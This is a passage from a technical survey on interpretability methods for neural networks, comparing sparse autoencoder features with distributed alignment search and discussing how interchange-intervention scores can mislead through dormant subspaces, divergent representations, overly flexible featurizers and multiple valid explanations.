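| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model through small added matrices, and ReFT-r1, which the paper introduces, trains one direction for both detection and steering. The two SAE rows are the most relevant to causal variables. Using labeled examples to choose the feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering, so many of the automatic descriptions had identified the wrong feature for detection. The difference between detection and steering is even clearer for the linear probe, which has excellent detection but almost no effect on the text. Wu and colleagues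 nonetheless attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to shallow descriptions, many of which concern single words.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied with a better way to label features. They collected posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features of Gemma-2-9B's autoencoders that were active on posts with a given tag. They discarded rare tags and features with little influence on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. To steer, they fixed a feature at a high value on every token.

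With this procedure, steering on several forums scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA and far above its result for SAEs. Prompting, the simplest baseline, still scored higher, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that autoencoders "*can* outperform simple baselines".

The comparison with LoRA is also uneven. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, while the new SAE scores come from Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, so the tags are probably easier. Jørgensen and Hansen answer that easier labels alone would not explain why their features nearly closed the gap with prompting on the rating for including the concept. They also present choosing a separate steering strength for each feature as a departure from AxBench, although AxBench reports choosing one for each concept.

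The reply makes a good case that AxBench underestimated how well some SAE features can steer. But neither paper tests whether a feature is a causal variable. If fixing a feature at a high value makes Gemma write about baseball, the feature can influence the output, but Gemma may not use it to answer an ordinary question about baseball. Unlike an interchange intervention, steering can set a feature to a value that no input would produce, and any text on the topic counts as a success.

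A feature that steers one concept may also change others. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that this can happen even when the features look independent on correlational measures and affect non-overlapping subspaces.

### Why the features might fall short

Reconstruction error is the easiest explanation to test, because a researcher can encode and decode a vector without swapping anything. When Chaudhary and Geiger did this at layer 1 of GPT-2, using the prompts for the country swaps, the model kept 95% of its knowledge of the cities with OpenAI's autoencoder but only 56% with Bloom's. Lost information may therefore explain much of the weakness of Bloom's features, but a 5% loss can't explain the gap of about 21 points between OpenAI's features and DAS. The 2025 benchmark added the lost information back after decoding, and SAE features still did worse than the original coordinates.

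(The figure for one Apollo autoencoder was 1%, which is hard to reconcile with the 86% correct countries in the table, since a swap also gives the model a decoded vector.)

A second possibility is that the autoencoder divides concepts in the wrong places. Karvonen and colleagues describe *feature absorption*, which happens when one concept implies another. Because every pig is a mammal, an autoencoder can represent a pig with one active feature instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig". Being in France likewise implies being in Europe, and if a "France" feature also represented "Europe", no mask could change the continent of Paris without affecting its country. Chaudhary and Geiger did not test for this, but it would explain how an autoencoder could preserve both facts and still fail to separate them.

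Larger dictionaries also tend to split a concept into narrower features. In SAEBench, most designs got worse at separating concepts as their dictionaries grew, while Matryoshka autoencoders improved. Karvonen and colleagues think the Matryoshka hierarchy prevents excessive splitting. Splitting alone is less of an obstacle to a swap, because a mask can select all the narrower features together.

The researcher might also miss the right feature even when it exists. AxBench shows this for detection, and the synthetic calibration of causal sparse distillation shows it for binary masks. In other cases, training might never have produced the feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained autoencoders on synthetic vectors built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, almost all of them among the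 most common, although the reconstructions explained 71% of the variance. The fourth design recovered 43%. An autoencoder that reconstructs well could therefore still lack a feature for an uncommon variable.

Some variables may not correspond to a few sparse directions. In the Clock account of addition, each number is represented as an angle on a dial, which DAS could swap between inputs by exchanging a two-dimensional subspace. An autoencoder with one active feature at a time would need 32 directions around the dial to keep the error below 10% of the dial's radius. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues similarly propose that hidden vectors contain a low-dimensional part that matters to the computation but is too densely active for sparse features to capture. They add a small linear channel beside the autoencoder to absorb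 this part.

The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the researcher overlooked the feature, a better search could find it. If the feature is missing or absorbed, the researcher would need a new autoencoder. If the variable isn't sparse, training a larger autoencoder of the same kind would not solve the problem.

### Features as suggestions

The fact that SAE features do worse than DAS is weak evidence against them, because DAS trains on the answers that the test requires, while an autoencoder trains without those answers and learns features that can serve many variables. Doing worse than the original coordinates is stronger evidence, since those were not trained for the task either. The mixture of factor analyzers also learns without labels, and it outperformed SAE features on every city attribute, so lack of supervision is only part of the explanation.

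The strongest argument for sparse autoencoders is that they can suggest variables nobody has thought of, whereas DAS can only look for a variable that someone has already proposed. Early work on small transformers found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology without anyone specifying those concepts in advance.

A readable feature is only a hypothesis about the network, because an understandable description is poor evidence that the feature is one of the network's own units. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports interpretability scores of 0.87 for partly random autoencoders and 0.90 for fully trained ones. A researcher who notices a feature that is active on European cities can write down a causal model with a continent variable and use swaps to test whether the feature encodes it. If the feature fails but a DAS subspace succeeds on new cities, the autoencoder has suggested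 a useful variable without isolating it.

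## What a high interchange score does and does not show

Researchers usually take a high IIA as evidence that a network stores the algorithm's variable at the place they swapped and uses that variable. Work published between 2023 and 2025 identified several ways swaps can succeed when that conclusion is wrong or is only one of many that fit the results.

### A direction the network does not normally use

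Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network with three hidden units that copies its input, a single number x, to its output:

$$\mathbf{h} = x\,(1, 0, 1), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\cdot h_3.$$

The third unit carries x to the output. The first unit also equals x, but it is *causally disconnected*, meaning that it does not affect the output. The second unit is *dormant*, meaning that it is 0 for every input, although any other value would change the output.

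Suppose the base input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 5. If the causal variable is x, a successful swap makes the output 5.

| Direction swapped | Hidden vector after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), the disconnected unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0), the dormant unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1), the unit that carries x | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, a mixture of the first two | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

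In the last row, the two hidden vectors differ by (4, 0, 4). The component of that difference along (1, 1, 0)/√2 is 4/√2, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base vector. This component comes entirely from the first unit's difference, but the swap puts half of that difference into the second unit, whose value the output doubles. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the mixed direction has an IIA of 100% even though the second unit does nothing when the network runs normally. The directions that made a language model say "dog" or "give" in CausalGym can arise from the same kind of mixture.

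The hidden layer of a transformer's MLP is a likely place for such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, this layer has 3,072 units, but the MLP adds a vector of only 768 coordinates to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer, the *null space* of the MLP's output weights, therefore have no effect on later computation. Activity in the null space can still vary with a causal variable, because the MLP's input comes from the residual stream, which may encode that variable.

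Makelov and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object task, with the position of the repeated name as the causal variable. The 2023 study that introduced the task had found that the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small contributes little to it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in that MLP's hidden layer and another in the residual stream just after it, both at the last token.

Each cell below gives two percentages. The first is the average reduction in the logit difference between the correct name and the other name. At 100% the difference is gone, and above 100% it has reversed. The second is the share of swaps that changed the model's answer to the other name.

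| What the swap exchanges | MLP hidden layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8 / 0.0 | 123.6 / 54.8 |
| DAS direction | 46.7 / 4.2 | 140.7 / 74.8 |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 / 0.2 | 127.5 / 63.1 |
| Disconnected part alone | 0 / 0.0 | 13.9 / 0.4 |

(No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so there the researchers removed the part that the three most important later attention heads ignore.)

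The MLP direction behaves like the mixture in the small network. Removing the part of it that the model provably ignores eliminates most of its effect, and swapping the whole hidden layer doesn't reproduce that effect. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect in both tests.

Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. They expect such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The variable reaches such an MLP even if the MLP doesn't use it. Searching the residual stream is safer because every update at a token position goes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the swap.

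### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They argue that the test of removing the disconnected part would also reject good explanations, and they use the small network to show this.

The output weights there are (0, 2, 1), so their null space includes (0, −1, 2) as well as the first unit. Even the third unit, which carries x, is therefore partly disconnected. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along this vector gives an output of 1.8, far below 5, so the best direction in the network seems to fail.

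But their calculation uses a vector that is too short. A swap along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and after rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the output is 5. The third unit therefore passes the test, but so does the mixed direction, because (0, 2, 1) is the only direction that affects the output, and whatever remains of any other direction must lie along it. The test can't separate the good direction from the bad one in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the small example, since rotating the hidden layer can exchange the roles of the directions. Evidence for an illusion therefore has to come from real models.

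The reply has a stronger argument there. Wu and colleagues consider an IIA of 4.2% a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 answers 91.6% of the questions correctly. They also show that the other measure can mislead, because an intervention that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the model's preference without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to a behavior, so a component is important if intervening on it removes half the preference. Both points are reasonable, but a researcher who judged the MLP direction by IIA would have discarded it.

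The MLP directions worked better in a second experiment, on facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Swapping one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the effect again disappeared without the disconnected part. But the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this tests only the hypothesis "return the counterfactual's answer" and that the direction would probably not work for other facts. So neither experiment shows an MLP direction with a high IIA on new inputs.

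Researchers still disagree about what these directions mean. Wu and colleagues regard them as facts about the network's geometry, since hidden vectors naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues discuss a similar reading, in which the MLP has two subspaces that both carry the variable and cancel each other out. The small network can be described this way, since swapping along (1, 1, 0) adds 4 to the output, swapping along (1, −1, 0) subtracts 4, and swapping along both leaves it unchanged. But Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that all the MLPs between two communicating components contain such pairs, particularly as random weights produce the same effect.

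The two groups agree about where GPT-2 stores the position of the name. In their own runs of DAS, Wu and colleagues got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They traced the information to the layer's attention heads, whose combined output reached 48%. Most of the language-model experiments in earlier sections also used the residual stream, so this problem is less likely to affect them. It still could, because the control tasks in CausalGym used the residual stream too.

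### Hidden vectors that no input produces

The swap along the mixed direction gave the small network the hidden vector (3, 2, 1), which no input can produce. An interchange intervention inserts only values that the network has on some input, but combining them with the rest of the base vector may create a vector that no input produces. This could not happen in the AND network from the first section, but only because its four inputs covered every combination.

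Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions commonly produce new combinations of hidden values. Suppose the hidden vectors for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the center. The researchers prove that exchanging coordinates will eventually produce a point outside the original shape unless that shape is a box aligned with the axes. They also measured a shift away from the usual distribution of hidden vectors with three methods used on language models: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing vectors with a sparse autoencoder, and running Boundless DAS.

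This shift, which they call *divergence*, is harmless if later computation ignores it. This happens when the change lies in the null space of the next weights. It can also happen when the network uses only a variable's sign. Suppose the variable's coordinate is usually 1 when some other quantity is low and 3 when that quantity is high. A swap could combine the value 1 with a high quantity for the first time, but the sign is still positive, so the output can't change.

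Whether divergence is harmless also depends on what the researcher is claiming. A change that cancels out by the end of a layer doesn't affect a claim about the layer's output, but it can invalidate a claim about the steps inside the layer.

Harmful divergence activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is silent on real inputs. Grant and colleagues construct an example with four input coordinates and three units:

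$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$
$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units add up to more than 0. The experimenter tries to turn class B into class A by adding the average difference between the classes, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Hidden vector | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
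|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B vector after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B vector after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

After the intervention, both B vectors count as class A, but the first one does so only through u₃, which is 0 for every real input of either class. We therefore learn nothing from the result about how the network normally recognizes class A.

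A hidden pathway can also have effects that the experimenter doesn't see. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a third class, C, which depends partly on a number supplied by the context. With real hidden vectors, the network outputs C only when this number is above 1.25. After the intervention on the first B vector, it outputs C at 0.75 and above. An experimenter who tested only contexts that supply numbers below 0.75 would see the expected answer every time.

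### A loss that keeps swaps closer to real vectors

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the DAS loss. They average the hidden vectors of real inputs whose variables have the values that the swap is supposed to produce. If that average is $\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{CL}}$ and the vector after the swap is $\mathbf{h}'$, the extra term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{h}'-\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbf{h}'\cdot\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{CL}}}{\lVert\mathbf{h}'\rVert_2\,\lVert\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert_2}.$$

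The subscript stands for "counterfactual latent". The term is small when the two vectors are close together and point the same way.

The choice of target can determine which direction a loss favors. In the copying network, the real hidden vectors lie on the line through the origin and (1, 0, 1). The good swap produces (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 from that line, and the bad swap produces (3, 2, 1), which is 2.45 from it. A penalty for leaving the normal range would therefore favor the wrong direction. The new loss favors the right one because it compares both results with (5, 0, 5), the real vector for an input of 5. The squared distance is 16 for the good swap and 24 for the bad one.

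When Grant and colleagues repeated the Alpaca price experiment with a small weight on this loss, divergence fell and IIA stayed the same. So at least some of the divergence that the original method produced seems unnecessary for getting the high score for Alpaca's boundary checks.

They also tried a version that applies only to the subspaces of the causal variables and doesn't use the network's outputs. On synthetic data with ten classes, it reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA above 99% either way. The alignments it learned also transferred better to classes absent from training. Across these runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in how well an alignment transferred.

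This second version has worked only on synthetic data, and neither version distinguishes harmful divergence from harmless divergence. Grant and colleagues point out that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. An average can also be a poor target. In their example, the two class A vectors average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), for which all three units are 0, so the network doesn't assign it to class A.

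### A map that can fit any algorithm

The misleading directions above are all linear. Some networks store variables non-linearly, as the onion representations show, and the natural response is to allow more flexible featurizers. Sutter and colleagues prove that without any limit on the featurizer, a perfect IIA says nothing about which algorithm a network uses. Their theorem requires five conditions:

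1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs always produce different hidden vectors, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden vector that produces it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these conditions and any algorithm for the task, there is an invertible map for each layer under which every interchange intervention succeeds.

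The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights and unlimited precision almost surely meets the second. The third can fail when a model has many more possible outputs than hidden dimensions, but language models seem able to produce nearly every output in practice.

For example, suppose a network computes the sum of three numbers from the first section by adding x, y and z in one step, without ever computing S = x + y. We want a map that makes the network appear to compute S anyway.

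By condition 2, no other input has the same hidden vector as (1, 2, 3), so the map itself can identify the input and compute x + y = 3. It stores this sum in one coordinate and information about z in others. Now we replace the stored sum with the 9 from the counterfactual input (4, 5, 6), so the algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12. By condition 3, the network outputs 12 from some hidden vector, and we can define the map so that its inverse sends the new combination to that vector. We can do this separately for every combination, and condition 1 limits how many there are. If nothing is swapped, the inverse returns the original vector, and condition 5 ensures that the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's.

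The swap succeeds on every pair, but the map itself does the addition. A rotation can't do this because it applies the same rule to every vector, so it can't assign each combination its own destination.

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. They prove that the map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned version would work on new inputs.

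### Perfect scores on untrained language models

Experiments showed that training can find such maps, even for networks that fail the theorem's fifth condition. The small untrained equality network described earlier was one case. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on completing sentences with the indirect object. The causal variable was the order of the two names, which determines the right answer. Their featurizer was a *reversible residual network*, a neural network with an exact inverse.

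With this featurizer, IIA reached 100% on models with random weights at every size. The fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task, could also be aligned with the algorithm, though less accurately.

The researchers then followed the 410-million-parameter model through its training. The model started to do the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer featurizer had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, so its score did not show when the model learned the task. Featurizers with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. A linear map came close to a perfect score only at the end, and its IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

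This makes the linear map look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may also have learned part of the task.

In a stricter test, where the training and test sentences had no names in common, the flexible maps had low IIA on the test sentences. One explanation is that the featurizer had learned which hidden vectors make the model produce each training name, which would not help with new names.

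Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A researcher who allows only linear maps will miss variables that a network stores in other ways, but one who allows any map can find whatever algorithm they look for. Nobody has a principled rule for deciding how flexible a map to allow. Researchers faced the same question with probes, since a powerful probe can learn a task by itself, and they never fully settled it.

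### Many explanations of one small network

Even the most restrictive featurizer, which uses the neurons unchanged, can leave much undecided. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough to check possible explanations exhaustively.

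Many algorithms compute XOR. One computes "a or b" and "a and b", then checks whether the first is true and the second false. Another computes "a but not b" and "b but not a", then checks whether either is true. These two algorithms have different intermediate variables. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for XOR within the depth they considered.

For this network they tested only two of the candidate algorithms, trying every way of matching the variables to groups of neurons. Both algorithms had alignments with an IIA of 100%, 159 in total, not counting any that a broader alignment already included.

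They also worked in the other direction, starting with parts of the network, and found 85 subnetworks that each compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each subnetwork's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations across all 85.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. The second kind of disagreement is less serious, because a network could store the same variable in two places, and both alignments would then be partly right. The finding that two different algorithms fit perfectly is harder to dismiss.

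The simplicity of the task probably contributes. XOR has four possible inputs, which make only 16 ordered pairs, so a wrong hypothesis has few chances to fail (the experiment added noise to the inputs, but this doesn't change the logic). A language task can provide thousands of pairs that differ in informative ways.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of subnetwork interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network to compute more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations up to four gates, with no clear change beyond that.

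Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its final layers, which contained 3,209 valid subnetworks. The experiment did not use interchange interventions, so it is only indirect evidence about alignments in big models. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently from their small networks, but argue that anyone who believes they do should explain why.

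They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. If the aim is to predict and control a network's behavior, several explanations may serve equally well. On this view, part of the disagreement about subspace illusions is about aims. The mixed direction in the copying network works well for controlling the output, and it misleads only someone who wants to know how the number normally reaches the output.

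### What each remedy rules out

Restricting the featurizer to linear maps excludes the lookup tables in Sutter and colleagues' proof, but not the direction in GPT-2's MLP, which is linear, or the competing accounts of the XOR network, which need no featurizer. A linear search also misses onion representations. A compromise is to report IIA for several featurizers of increasing flexibility, as Sutter and colleagues did. If only the most flexible one scores well, the score may reflect the featurizer's computation rather than the network's. This comparison would make the non-linear entries to the 2025 shared task easier to interpret.

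Testing on new inputs rules out memorization, provided that the test changes the right thing. The flexible maps on Pythia did well on new sentences with familiar names but failed on unfamiliar names. The alignment found in an untrained LLaMA also failed when the prompts changed. But GPT-2's MLP direction kept its effect with new names and templates, because its disconnected part distinguishes the two name orders in any sentence of this type and its dormant part can influence the output in any of them. An effect can therefore generalize to new inputs and still depend on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

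Untrained controls measure how much a search can achieve when the network has learned nothing. They are most informative when the control scores high. Because a featurizer got perfect scores on random Pythia models, its perfect score on a trained model is no evidence of what that model has learned. A low score on a random network is less informative, because a trained network has more useful directions for a search to exploit. For example, its later layers can already turn a signal about name position into a name. Makelov and colleagues dealt with this by randomizing only the MLP they were studying and leaving the rest of GPT-2 intact. The swap still worked, so its success could not depend on what that MLP had learned.

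The most direct test for a dormant pathway is to check the parts of a successful swap. The experimenter can remove whatever later layers ignore, or swap the whole vector, and see whether the effect survives. The first check can be inconclusive, as the copying network shows. The second can give a false alarm, because a whole vector carries other information that may interfere. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 had a somewhat larger effect than the whole vector and still passed the other tests. A direction that works when the whole vector has no effect, as in the MLP, is more suspicious. For divergence, Grant and colleagues suggest reporting how far the swapped vectors are from real ones and checking whether any normally inactive units become active.

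Agreement between methods helps only if they could fail in different ways. DAS and Boundless DAS learn from the same counterfactual outputs, so they could both find the same dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues made a better comparison for the residual stream by calculating, without training on the model's answers, which direction most strongly shifts the attention of the later heads that copy the name. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the DAS direction, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Swapping the calculated direction also changed 45.1% of the answers. These results link the DAS direction to a specific part of the model that uses it, which a high IIA alone can't do.

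None of these checks can distinguish between two algorithms that both pass. To do that, researchers need inputs on which the algorithms predict different outputs after a swap, and the XOR network may have none. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, since two quite different explanations may differ in size by only one unit. They suggest a stricter use of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for any part it leaves out. This would be difficult even for a small network. For a language model, it is more practical to test several plausible algorithms on the same pairs, as the Alpaca study did with four, and to report all that fit.
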